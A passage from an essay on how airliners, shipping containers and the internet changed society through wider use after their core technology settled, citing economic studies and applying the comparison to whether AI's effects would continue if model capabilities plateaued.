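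Planes were still getting faster during all of this, so isolating the effects of wider use at constant speed requires a different test. *Long-Range Growth* (Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2016) uses the rules on pilots' working hours. Flights of more than 12 hours need extra crew, and an airliner covers about 6,000 miles in that time. Cities just under 6,000 miles apart are therefore much more likely to have a direct flight than cities just over 6,000 miles apart. Shanghai and Milan, 5,650 miles apart, have had one since 2003, while Shanghai and Madrid, 6,350 miles apart, had none before 2016. Nothing else about a city should change at exactly 6,000 miles, so any difference in its economy is probably due to the flights.

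Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott applied this to 819 cities, measuring economic activity by the brightness of night-time lights in satellite images. Places near airports with many potential destinations just under the threshold grew faster between 1992 and 2010. Additional connections explain about 6% of the growth in night-time light for the median place. Direct flights also led companies to buy or set up businesses at the other end, and about three-quarters of the new ownership links ran from rich countries to middle-income ones. The gains did not appear to come at the expense of places further from the airports. But the poorest cities got no new flights even when geography favoured them, because airlines did not find them worth connecting.

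Cruising speed hardly changed in this period, from Mach 0.84 for the 747 of 1970 to Mach 0.85 for the 787, but aircraft improved in other ways. The threshold mattered more after Boeing and Airbus introduced new long-range models between 1989 and 1994, so the study measures the spread of flying together with gains in range.

*Airports and Urban Growth* (Blonigen and Cristea, 2012) comes closer to isolating the effect of air traffic. In 1978 the US government stopped controlling airline routes and fares, which unexpectedly increased air service in some cities and reduced it in others without requiring new aircraft. Across almost 300 metropolitan areas over two decades, more air service made population, income and employment grow faster, by amounts that depended on a city's size and industries.

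Air freight affected national incomes. Some pairs of countries are close by air but far apart by sea, so they gained more as aircraft improved. Feyrer (2019) uses this difference in *Trade and Income* to estimate that a 10% increase in trade raises income by about 5%. He also estimates that the trade growth predicted from geography explains roughly 17% of the variation in countries' income growth between 1960 and 1995. That period includes both the arrival of jets and the long plateau after it, so the estimates don't show how much of the effect came from each.

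### A risk that grew with traffic

Infectious diseases travel with passengers, and more passengers mean earlier arrivals. A simple model shows how much earlier. Suppose the number of infected people in a city doubles every *T* days, and infected people fly as often as anyone else. If everyone starts to fly *k* times as often, the first infected traveller leaves earlier by about

*T* × log₂(*k*) days.

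Passenger numbers have risen 16-fold since 1970 while the world's population has slightly more than doubled, so the average person now flies about seven times as often. In an outbreak that doubles every five days, this extra flying would make the first infected traveller leave about two weeks earlier. Cutting a 12-hour flight to five hours would bring that traveller only seven hours sooner. Faster aircraft would add little to the danger, because ordinary jets already cross the world faster than most infections produce symptoms.

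Travel restrictions also seem to be a weak defence on their own. In the model, a 60% cut in travel from the first day of an outbreak would delay the first infected traveller by 1.3 doublings, or just under a week. In April 2020, as governments closed borders against COVID-19, airlines grounded 66% of the world's commercial fleet, and passenger numbers for the year fell by 60.2%, according to Passenger Terminal Today. The industry lost $126 billion that year and a million jobs disappeared. Airlines can't remove the cause of the spread the way crash investigators can permanently remove a fault from every aircraft of the same type, because infections spread when people travel, which is the purpose of an airline.

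### What planners in the 1960s got wrong

Planners expected airliners to keep getting faster. In the early 1960s Alan Boyd, who chaired the US airline regulator, said that Mach 3 was "staring us in the face", as Ausrotas records. Boeing put its best engineers on the supersonic 2707 and treated the 747 as a stopgap. It expected airlines to convert the 747 into a freighter once passengers had moved to supersonic jets, so it gave the plane a hump to make freight easier to load. The 747 instead became the most popular passenger jet of its kind, and Boeing built more than 1,500 of them.

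Hammarskjöld's 1969 article forecast both speed and traffic, so the two forecasts can be compared. He expected Concorde by about 1973 and a larger American supersonic airliner four or five years later. Concorde came three years late and was never widely adopted, and the American aircraft never entered service. He also reported forecasts of 580 million passengers in 1975 and 770 million in 1980. In ICAO's series, traffic reached about those levels in 1978 and 1985. The traffic errors may be smaller, because the United Nations' yearbook for 1978 gives 678 million passengers for that year, 100 million more than ICAO's series. The yearbook perhaps counts more airlines.

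Traffic was not always easy to forecast, however. The same article predicted that air freight would grow more than eightfold between 1968 and 1980, but it grew 3.4-fold and did not reach the predicted level until 1993.

Several effects of flying followed from passenger numbers alone. Hammarskjöld foresaw mass tourism, congested airports and a need for many more hotels, none of which required supersonic aircraft. Fuel use was also roughly predictable. If fuel per passenger-kilometre fell by 70% while passenger-kilometres rose about 24-fold, total fuel use rose about sevenfold. IPCC's *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* describes similar projections, including one in which demand grows by 5.2% a year, rising more than 12-fold between 1991 and 2041. Someone with a traffic forecast and the formula for epidemics could also have predicted that diseases would arrive sooner.

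The same forecaster would have mispredicted crash deaths, because traffic figures don't show how much safer each flight will become. They also couldn't show which cities would gain most. Shanghai had far more potential destinations just inside the 6,000-mile limit than Jakarta did, but this mattered little until long-range aircraft arrived, twenty years after Hammarskjöld wrote.

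## What did shipping containers change once the container was standard?

Unlike airliners, which stopped getting faster because extra speed wasn't profitable, shipping containers stopped changing because governments and shipping companies settled on standard sizes so that ships, cranes, trains and lorries anywhere could handle the same box. Most of the container's effect on trade came after that.

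A container is a metal box that cranes can move between ships, trains and lorries while the goods stay inside. *The Box*, Levinson's history of container shipping, describes how a crane in Newark, New Jersey, lifted 58 truck bodies onto a refitted oil tanker on 26 April 1956. Five days later the ship reached Houston, where 58 lorries were waiting. Malcolm McLean, who owned a trucking business, had organised the voyage because American highways were becoming congested.

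Other companies then introduced boxes in whatever sizes suited their cargo. In 1961 a US regulator set standard lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, according to *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2013). The International Organization for Standardization adopted those lengths in 1964, along with a few smaller ones, and agreed standards for strength and lifting in 1965. Container services between the United States and Europe began in 1966, and 20 of 22 industrial countries had a container port or rail terminal by 1970. Most containers today are still 20 or 40 feet long and 8 feet wide.

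Almost everything around the container kept changing. The average new container ship was five times as large in 1990 as in 1960, according to *All aboard*, a study of how ports affect cities (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2024). Manufacturers developed refrigerated containers for food. Leasing companies let shippers rent containers instead of buying them, and transport firms increasingly used computers to track containers.

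### How a box reorganised trade

Before containers, dockers moved sacks, barrels and crates one at a time, a method called break-bulk shipping. Ports were often the most expensive part of a journey. For a truckload of medicine sent from Chicago to Nancy, France, port costs made up 49% of the total and the ocean crossing 24%. Ships spent about two-thirds of their time in port.

Containers removed most of the time ships spent in port. Ducruet and colleagues cite a 1971 estimate by San Francisco's port commission that a container ship could unload and load within 48 hours, a tenth of the time ships used to need. If a ship spent two-thirds of each round trip in port, cutting its port time to a tenth would shorten the trip by 60% and let it make 2.5 times as many trips. Doubling its speed at sea would have shortened the original trip by only a sixth.

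Faster loading made larger ships worthwhile, because a large ship costs too much to leave idle in port for weeks. By one estimate that Ducruet and colleagues cite, carrying a container costs about half as much on a ship that holds 5,000 twenty-foot containers as on one that holds 2,500.

Large ships save money by stopping at fewer ports, so cargo had to travel further over land. In 1965, ships sailing from Europe to Australia loaded at any of 11 European ports. By 1972 the trade went through Hamburg, Rotterdam and Tilbury. Railways connected these ports to inland factories and brought landlocked Austria and Switzerland into the container network.

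Cargo owners benefited from faster and safer journeys. The trip between Europe and Australia fell from 70 days to 34, which halved the cost of the capital tied up in goods in transit. Insurance on that route fell from £0.24 a ton to £0.04, because cargo in a sealed box was harder for dockers to steal or damage.

Levinson argues in *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York* that cheap cargo handling meant factories had less need to be near their suppliers and customers, so manufacturing left the cities, first for other parts of the country and then for other countries. Companies could also split production, making parts in one country and assembling them in another. Trade statistics count a part each time it crosses a border, so this made trade grow faster than the output of finished goods.

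Freight rates alone don't show most of these changes. Bernhofen and colleagues cite research showing that ocean freight rates rose between 1974 and 1984, when expensive oil wiped out the savings from containers. But a day less in transit is worth between 0.6% and 2.1% of a good's value, according to an estimate cited by Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua (2018) in *The Local Impact of Containerization*, so arriving a week earlier is worth 4% to 15%. Containers also made shipping cheaper than it would otherwise have been, even if fuel prices hid the saving. Coşar and Demir (2017), in *Shipping inside the Box*, found that containers cut variable shipping costs by 16% to 22% over a typical distance compared with break-bulk shipping.

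### How much extra trade did containers cause?

World trade grew about sevenfold in real terms between the early 1960s and 1990, but tariffs also fell in those years. To isolate the effect of containers, Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller used differences in when countries adopted them. Of the 157 countries in their data, 122 opened their first container port or rail terminal between 1966 and 1983, and the other 35 had none by 1990.

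They then followed trade in hundreds of product categories between each pair of countries from 1962 to 1990, and checked whether it grew faster once both countries could handle containers. They removed the effects of anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given year, such as a recession, or one product worldwide, such as a jump in its price.

In the 2013 working paper, trade in suitable products between industrial countries rose by 320% in the five-year interval in which both countries became able to handle containers. It rose by 232%, 156% and 82% in the next three intervals. The paper's 20-year total, which is the sum of these increases, is 790%. The same calculation gives 45% for a free-trade agreement and 285% for joint membership of GATT, the main postwar treaty for cutting tariffs.

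The published version, *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (El-Sahli, Bernhofen and Kneller, 2016), also uses differences in how well products suited containers and how much of them was shipped that way. It again finds economically large initial and cumulative effects. Brooks and colleagues report its estimate as trade growth of more than 1,000% in the 15 years after 1966, which is higher than the working paper's figure and over a shorter period.

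These estimates are probably too high. Growth of 1,000% means trade became 11 times as large, but total world trade grew only about sevenfold over a longer period. The working paper also adds percentages that should be compounded. Successive increases of 320%, 232%, 156% and 82% would make trade about 65 times as large.

This is partly because the method compares pairs of countries with containers to pairs without them. If a British importer switches from a supplier in a country without containers to one in a country with them, the gap in trade between the two pairs widens, but total trade stays the same.

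The working paper's results also depend heavily on the few pairs of industrial countries that became able to use containers earlier or later than most, because 204 of the 231 pairs did so between the 1967 and 1972 observations. Products that didn't fit in containers gained almost as much as those that did. Bernhofen and colleagues suggest that cheap shipping of car parts also increased trade in finished cars. But the result could also mean that countries adopting containers together were becoming closer trading partners for other reasons.

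There is some evidence that containers caused a large increase in trade. Trade between industrial countries wasn't already growing unusually fast just before they adopted containers. In the wider sample of countries, trade was already growing unusually fast before adoption, so the working paper doesn't claim to have shown causation there.

Ducruet and colleagues used a model of the world economy to estimate what would have happened without containers in seaports. They found that containers raised the ratio of world trade to GDP by 4.2 percentage points and world welfare by 3.4%. These estimates don't count trade that only moved from one route to another as a gain, but they depend on the model's assumptions and leave out railway terminals.

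The timing of the effects is more convincing than their size. In Britain, the share of suitable cargo carried in containers rose from 20% in 1967 to about 80% in 1973 and then levelled off. In the working paper, trade between industrial countries kept growing faster for more than a decade after adoption. This would make sense if shippers switched to containers within a few years but took much longer to find new suppliers and move factories.

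### Who gained and who lost

Containers threatened dockers' jobs, and on the US West Coast the dockers' union accepted the new machinery in exchange for payment. Under an October 1960 agreement, employers paid $27.5 million into a fund for dockers over five and a half years, according to Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*. The agreement let employers bring in labour-saving machines and put four men instead of eight in a ship's hold. A second agreement in 1966 added $34.5 million. It offered men aged 62 or over with 25 years' service $13,000 to retire, and reduced the sum for each month they delayed.

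Employers seem to have got a good deal. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history page, says the first agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, seven times the size of the fund.

Containers were slow to reduce dock work. In 1966, ten years after McLean's first voyage, West Coast dockers worked 12% more hours than in 1960, because trade was growing. By 1977 they worked half as many hours as in 1960 while handling almost three times as much cargo. Their cost per hour had risen from $4.13 to $15.53, while US consumer prices had only about doubled. The dockers who stayed did well, and much of the loss probably fell on younger people who never got a job on the docks.

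Containers also let employers move work away from the docks, because other workers could pack them in inland warehouses. In 1971 and 1972, about 15,000 West Coast dockers went on strike for a total of 134 days, largely over who would pack containers (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Wage Chronology*, 1974). The settlement guaranteed fully registered dockers 36 hours' pay a week. It also taxed containers that other workers packed within 50 miles of a port, until a federal judge ruled the tax illegal.

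Dockers on the East Coast are still negotiating over machines. Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) reports that their union won a ban on full automation in January 2025 after threatening to strike, and that ports that bring in new machines must hire new workers. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* reports that the contract raises pay by 62% and runs until 2030.

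Old ports lost their business even when their cities fought to keep it. Manhattan had the world's largest port in 1956 and has no freight port today. In 1960 more than 75% of the cargo arriving in the New York area came through Manhattan or Brooklyn. By 1970 almost two-thirds came through New Jersey, according to Orszag's *One book explains the rise of globalization*. In Britain, London and Liverpool declined, while the small town of Felixstowe gained 40% of the country's container traffic, according to Postrel's *The Container That Changed the World*.

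Brooks and colleagues found that US counties within 100 km of a container port gained about 70% more population between 1950 and 2010 than counties more than 300 km from one. Container ports might have opened in places that were already growing, so they used the depth of harbours in 1953 to predict which ports would adopt containers. Container ships need deep harbours, but the smaller ships of the 1950s gained almost nothing from depths beyond 30 feet. Counties near very deep ports had grown no faster than others between 1910 and 1950, which supports the method. Wages near the ports didn't rise noticeably, and most of the growth went to counties that had started with few people and little manufacturing, where land was cheaper.

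Ducruet and colleagues found no population gain in the average port city worldwide. Modern terminals take up a lot of land, more than 30% of the metropolitan area in Antwerp and Rotterdam, and ships and lorries pollute the air. The two results may be compatible, because nearby towns can benefit from a port without giving up land for it.

The evidence on how shipping lines and their customers split the gains is indirect. Shipping lines paid for many of the first cranes because ports such as New York and London were reluctant to invest. But research quoted by Bernhofen and colleagues found that by the 1980s the industry had low profit margins and much better service. This suggests that competition led shipping lines to pass most of the savings on to retailers and manufacturers, and through them to shoppers. Levinson argues that cheap shipping helped Asia become the world's workshop.

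### What a forecaster could have known

Many transport analysts in the 1950s and 1960s thought containers would remain a niche technology. They could see that cranes were faster than dockers, but they underestimated how much else people would rebuild to suit containers. New York rebuilt a terminal with four piers in 1963, and by the mid-1970s it was practically useless for cargo.

That rebuilding is an example of *complementary investment*, the spending on training, new processes, buildings and rules that a technology needs before it brings its benefits. Between 1968 and 1973 the United States spent about $8 billion, in 2015 dollars, on container ports. Seattle's port quadrupled in area between 1961 and 1973. Railways mattered as well. Counting only container ports, and not rail terminals, lowered the working paper's estimate for industrial countries from 790% to 292%. In trade involving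 poorer countries, which had fewer railways, the immediate gain was similar but faded within five to ten years.

Knowing that container ports needed deep water and space would have helped predict where they would spread. Every US county within 300 km of a port more than 40 feet deep in 1953 was eventually within 300 km of a container port. No county whose nearby ports were all less than 20 feet deep ever came that close to one. San Francisco's piers were narrow and hemmed in by the city, which was also some sign that ships would go elsewhere, and many went to Oakland.

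A forecaster in 1956 could have estimated the savings on the docks from the amount of cargo and the cost of handling it. It would have been much harder to predict what companies would do with cheap shipping. The dock estimate assumes companies would keep sending the same goods between the same factories and shops, so it leaves out the factories that moved.

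## Which of the internet's effects came after its basic technology settled?

Like container shipping, the internet runs on standards that engineers settled early. These standards, called protocols, are shared rules for how computers cut data into packets, address them and put them back together. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the core design in 1974, and ARPANET, the American research network that grew into the internet, switched to it on 1 January 1983. Tim Berners-Lee later built the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages that runs on top of those protocols. His employer, the physics laboratory CERN, made it free for anyone to use in 1993. Engineers have upgraded these standards since, but a computer still fetches a web page in much the same way.

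Almost everything around the protocols kept improving. In about 2001, most users were still on 28k modems for an hour a day, according to a slide by CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet. At that speed, a 5-megabyte photo takes about 24 minutes to download. By 2010, 143 countries offered 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web use, according to the UN agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2010). By 2026, 97% of the world's population lived within reach of at least a 3G network and 59% within reach of 5G (ITU, 2026). Search engines and social networks also developed ranking algorithms, which choose what each user sees first.

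Only one layer of the internet reached a plateau. Crossing the Atlantic by air was no faster in 2012 than in 1970, but internet connections today are far better than any home connection in 2000. The internet is therefore a weaker test than air travel of what happens when a technology stops improving. For each of the internet's effects, it matters whether people could have produced it with the desktop computers and modems of 2000.

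### How use spread

| Year | Share of the world's population online |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.7% |
| 2000 | 6.7% |
| 2005 | 15.6% |
| 2010 | 28.5% |
| 2015 | 39.9% |
| 2020 | 59.3% |
| 2026 | 76% |

The figures up to 2020 come from FRED's *Internet users for the World* (2024), which copies World Bank data. The last figure comes from ITU, which revises its past estimates, so the change between the last two figures is approximate.

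Internet use grew fastest in percentage terms in the 1990s, but most people came online much later. Our World in Data's *The Internet's history has just begun* counts 413 million users in 2000. There are now 6.3 billion, so more than nine in ten came online after the dot-com boom. The largest one-year rise in the FRED series, 6.1 percentage points, came in 2020, 37 years after the core protocols began running, when the pandemic moved work and school online.

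This spread depended on the layers that kept improving. Wireless networks reached places without telephone lines, and phones cost less than computers. If going online still required a desktop computer and a modem, adoption would probably have levelled off long ago. The typical price of a basic mobile data plan has fallen to 1.2% of average income worldwide, but it is still 6.1% in the least developed countries. In low-income countries, 32% of people are online, compared with 93% in high-income ones.

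Data use differs even more than adoption between high-income and low-income countries. The average mobile broadband subscription uses 20 gigabytes a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones.

### Why investment crashed while use kept growing

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable across the country because they expected internet traffic to double about every three months. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who measured internet traffic at AT&T's research laboratory, recorded in *Internet growth myths* that *Business Week* printed that figure in October 2000. At that rate, traffic would grow 16-fold a year and, as CAIDA pointed out, by a factor of 16 million over six years, which is more than people with slow modems could have generated.

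The claim may have been true for a few months in 1995 and 1996. After that, traffic roughly doubled each year, according to Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*. The companies made a further mistake by applying the internet's supposed growth rate to their whole networks, although most of the traffic was something else. Odlyzko (2002), in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, estimated that at the end of 1997 the internet used 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was growing by 100% a year. Private data lines used 45% and grew by 40%, and voice calls used the other 45% and grew by 10%. If total demand in 1997 is set at 100, four years of growth at these rates gives

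10 × 2⁴ + 45 × 1.4⁴ + 45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 160 + 173 + 66 = 399.

Demand should therefore have risen about fourfold by the end of 2001, and by Odlyzko's estimate it did. Over the same four years, companies increased the miles of fibre fivefold, and new equipment that sends many colours of light down one fibre multiplied the capacity of each fibre by 100, so total potential capacity rose about 500-fold. In April 2001 companies were using less than 3% of the long-distance backbone, according to the Dallas Fed.

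The price of a fast link between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million a year in 2000 to $194,000 in 2002, according to Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*. Global Crossing, Williams Communications and other network owners filed for bankruptcy. Real US business investment in computers, software and communications equipment grew by 24% a year between 1995 and 2000, then fell by nearly 11% in 2001.

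Internet use kept growing through the two worst years of the dot-com crash. By Odlyzko's estimates, traffic on US backbones quadrupled between December 2000 and December 2002. The share of the world's population online rose from 6.7% to 10.5%. Americans' online spending rose from $27 billion in 2000 to $44 billion in 2002, according to FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026).

Cheap surplus fibre was part of the reason. US LEC, a North Carolina phone company, expanded across 11 states by leasing other companies' lines, and moved customers onto its own network only once it had enough of them to pay for it. But the surplus was in the cables between cities, while home users' connections were slow on the last stretch to their houses. Odlyzko estimated that carrying all US backbone traffic would cost about $2 billion a year, in a market for internet connections worth about $15 billion. Free long-distance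 fibre could therefore have cut the total bill by little more than an eighth.

It is also unclear how much of the surplus came from the bubble. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds that companies did not build too many physical networks. They swapped and leased routes among themselves, so the same cable could appear in several companies' totals. This is consistent with Odlyzko's figures, which show that better equipment added 20 times as much capacity as new fibre did. Most of the cheap capacity would probably have arrived without the bubble, though more slowly.

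The crash slowed the growth of revenue much more than the growth of use. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) estimates that internet companies' worldwide revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion by 2000. Growth then slowed about tenfold, and revenue is still below $10 trillion a year. The $800 billion must include far more than websites, since online shops in the US sold only $27 billion in 2000. Erdil counts at most two further doublings after inflation, though revenue close to $10 trillion would allow nearly three. Either way, annual revenue has risen by several times as much since 2000 as it did before.

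### Newspapers, shops, social media and fraud

Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified adverts, began in San Francisco in 1995 and spread to other American cities from 2000. Its pages were plain lists of text that a modem could load in seconds. In *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2014), Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu measured its effect on newspapers by comparing those that relied heavily on classified adverts with those that relied on them less, before and after Craigslist reached their area.

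Compared with other newspapers, those that relied more on classified adverts cut their classified rates by 20.7% after Craigslist arrived, raised subscription prices by 3.3%, lost 4.4% of their circulation and charged 3.1% less for other adverts. People who placed classified adverts saved about $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. Readers who had never used Craigslist paid more for their newspaper, because the adverts had been subsidising it. Comparing newspapers with each other removes much of the effect of the internet in general, which hurt all of them. The Pew Research Center estimates that US newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to less than $10 billion in 2020, and Craigslist can explain only some of that loss.

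Social media also began with technology that already existed. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, then at other colleges one group at a time, and admitted the general public in 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used student surveys from hundreds of American colleges to compare changes in mental health at colleges that had Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations more at colleges with Facebook, about 22% of the effect that other research finds for losing a job.

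Those students mostly used Facebook on computers, before smartphones and before ranking algorithms chose most of what people saw. The study therefore measures an effect of wider use and can't show whether later versions did more harm. Facebook may have spread in 2004 rather than 1999 because a social network needs most of a person's friends to be online already. If so, the effect depended on adoption reaching a certain level, which a forecaster could have anticipated without expecting any new invention.

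Physical shops lost business more slowly. Online sales made up less than 1% of American retail in 2000 and 16.9% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Census Bureau (2026). PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) reports that by the third quarter, online shops were taking nearly 18 cents of every retail dollar and almost a third of the growth in retail sales. Large chains began to close about a decade after the crash, including the bookseller Borders in 2011. Online retailers needed warehouses, delivery networks and customers willing to type in a card number, and they could get most of this with the web of 2000. Phones then let people shop anywhere.

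Online fraud has grown much faster than the number of people online. Americans reported losing $183 million to internet crime in 2005 and $16.6 billion in 2024, according to the FBI's complaint centre. Most American adults were already online in 2005, so new users can explain little of this 90-fold rise. Inflation and more frequent reporting explain some of it. Much of the rest probably comes from people doing more of their banking, investing and dating online, where criminals can reach them. Criminals also gained tools such as cryptocurrency, which lets victims make payments that no bank can reverse.

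The table sorts these effects, along with two that plainly needed better technology, by whether they could have happened with the equipment of 2000.

| Effect | Possible with a modem and a desktop? | What was missing in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Free classified adverts | Yes | Enough local users |
| Early social networks | Yes | Most of a user's friends |
| Online retail | Mostly | Warehouses, delivery, trust in online payment |
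| Online fraud | Partly | Money and personal lives online, payments that are hard to reverse |
| Streaming films | No | Fast home connections |
| Ranked video feeds on phones | No | Smartphones, fast wireless networks, better ranking |

### Cegłowski's forecast

In the 2014 talk that compares jets with the internet, Cegłowski predicted that the internet of 2060 would look "recognizably the same" as it did in 2014. He argued that computing now faced the same problems that had stopped airliners getting faster. Physical limits were making progress expensive. Around 2005 Intel gave up on a 7 GHz processor because it produced 150 watts of heat, and chipmakers began putting several slower processors, or cores, on each chip instead. Putting everything online was causing social harm. Most people also had enough computing power already, since they were happily switching from desktops to phones with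 weaker processors and less memory.

He expected engineers to concentrate on making devices cheaper, more efficient and available to everyone. He thought this was good news because people would keep finding uses that no designer had planned, as they had with an encyclopedia anyone could edit.

Twelve of the 46 years have passed, and some of this has held up well. People still use browsers, links and email, and the share of the world's population online has doubled since 2014, from 37.5% to 76%. But Cegłowski also dismissed the idea that AI would matter soon, saying that progress was "slow and linear" and that researchers could at best imperfectly simulate a worm with 302 neurons. METR's time horizons have since grown exponentially, and most working-age Americans now use generative AI.

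Cegłowski was wrong about AI partly because he looked at research on simulating brains in ever more detail, whereas modern AI came from training artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data, much of it text that people had put on the web. He was also wrong to think that exponential growth in computing would end when processors stopped getting faster. Programmers in 2014 were still struggling to use many cores at once, but training an AI model takes enormous numbers of calculations that chips can do side by side. And he didn't foresee that AI developers would become customers who always wanted more computing power.

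His narrower prediction could still come true. Most people reach AI through a website or an app, over the same protocols as before, so the internet of 2060 might look familiar even if people use it in unfamiliar ways. Stable protocols helped new uses spread, because a company with a new product could reach billions of people without building a new network.

### What forecasters in 2000 expected

Forecasters made their worst numerical error about traffic, because they ignored the available data. They were better at predicting which new services would come than when. Companies tried for years before the crash to sell video on demand and videoconferencing, with little success. Robert Atkinson, a telecoms researcher at Columbia University, told Gerena that people resist a service above a certain price, and that the market "explodes" once the price comes close to it. Video on demand had to wait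 for cheap, fast connections. Videoconferencing worked well by the 2010s, but most offices did not adopt it until the pandemic forced them to, so habit caused the last part of the delay.

The growth of social networks and the collapse of classified advertising were harder to foresee, although neither needed much bandwidth. Nobody could have inferred them from a forecast of traffic or connection speeds. Predicting them would have required asking what people would do once nearly everyone they knew was online, and which businesses depended on many people being offline.

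Odlyzko's 2002 slides contain examples of both kinds of error. He rightly rejected the claim that everything happened faster in "Internet time", and expected new technologies to still take about a decade to spread. But he also predicted that people would download files instead of streaming them, and said that internet costs did not threaten Blockbuster, then the largest chain of video rental shops. Streaming was a negligible part of the traffic he had measured, and home connections were too slow for it. On the same slide he joked that the post already gave everyone broadband at home. By then Netflix was renting out DVDs through its website and posting them to customers. It had more than six million subscribers by the end of 2006, before it began streaming films, and Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010.

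## How far do these comparisons hold for AI?

The histories of airliners, containers and the internet support an argument about AI:

1. Past technologies changed society mostly through diffusion, not through gains in performance.
2. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change before a technology pays off.
3. AI is like those technologies in both respects.
4. So if AI reached a plateau now, most of its effects would still be to come.

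### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for the first three claims is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay by two Princeton computer scientists for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant. They separate the invention of new methods, the development of products, the adoption of those products, and the slower changes in work, law and habits that make them useful. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen.

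Some lessons come only from use, which is one limit on how fast AI can spread. Newman (2025), in *Lab vs. Life*, quotes the example of a tool made by the health records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Newman contrasts self-driving cars, which developers have had to test on real roads for two decades, with AlphaZero, a program that took three hours to teach itself to play chess better than any human. AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself, but a hospital can't find out that way how its staff will respond to an alarm.

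The researchers have kept this view as models have improved. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep rising quickly but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. For example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They think researchers should ask how to make testing faster instead of treating the delay as permanent.

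In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so a disappointing new model is no evidence for their thesis. If they are right, a plateau would make little difference at first. Hospitals that need five years to reorganise around today's models would be in much the same position in 2031 whether or not better models had appeared.

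*AI as Normal Technology* doesn't argue that most of AI's effects would survive a plateau. It describes a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and some of the effects it describes would need that progress. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan foresees AI to which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions, which hardly sounds normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by another critic, accepts that diffusion is slow but argues that the original essay understates AI's impact. Both objections are mainly about how powerful AI will become, so they matter less if we assume the best models stop improving.

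The thesis also provides little information about the size of any effect. Its core idea is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and Narayanan and Kapoor call this "a very weak claim". They add that nobody knows what AI's social effects will be in three to five years, even if capabilities stay as they are.

### Steam engines and electric motors

*Big tech transitions are slow* (Crawford, 2024) gives older examples of slow adoption. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to power ships and trains. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after Newcomen built his engine.

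This is good evidence that transitions are slow, but it is also evidence against the idea that most of AI's effects would still be to come after a plateau. Most of the delays Crawford lists came from engineering problems. Newcomen's engine produced only back-and-forth motion, which suited pumps but not mills. It burned so much fuel that it was economical mainly at coal mines, and it could fill a small shed. If steam engines had stopped improving in 1712, they would probably have stayed at the mines.

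The electric motor fits the argument better. Inventors developed it in the late 1800s, but it took about fifty years to transform factories. Owners had to give each machine its own motor, rather than just replace one big steam engine with one big motor, and then rearrange the building around the flow of materials. *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, extends the point to general-purpose technologies (GPTs) as a group. Steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades to have a large effect because firms had to reorganise and invest in whatever else the technology needed.

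AI at its December 2026 level resembles the motor in some jobs and Newcomen's engine in others. When software can check the results, as in much programming, models can already do long tasks, and firms mainly need to reorganise. In jobs that people learn by doing, the models fall short. Even the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects *superintelligence* (AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field) by 2030, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. He blames the models' lack of basic learning abilities. If models stopped improving, firms could not make up for that lack by reorganising.

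### Technologies that levelled off and then shrank

Airliners, containers and the internet all kept spreading after some part of their technology settled, and they are familiar examples partly because they succeeded. Other technologies levelled off and then declined. No airline has flown a supersonic airliner since Concorde retired. Germany got more than a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power around 2000 and closed its last reactors in April 2023. Newman also lists the Segway scooter, virtual reality and 3D printers, which have so far mostly fallen short of the hype. AI Impacts recorded when performance stopped improving but not how usage changed afterwards, so its list can't show how often technologies keep spreading during a plateau.

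Most working-age Americans already use generative AI, so it has avoided the most common way to fail, which is never to catch on. It is also less likely to fail because it costs too much, as Concorde did, since the cost of a fixed AI task keeps falling.

Nuclear power is a more worrying precedent because Germans relied on it before their government abandoned it. AI already faces similar resistance. Kapoor and colleagues mention opposition to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on AI that gives legal advice. Years without impressive new models could weaken the argument that a country will fall behind if it restricts AI. Restrictions would limit AI's effects in some countries and professions, but probably not everywhere, since France kept most of its reactors.

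### Software on devices people already own

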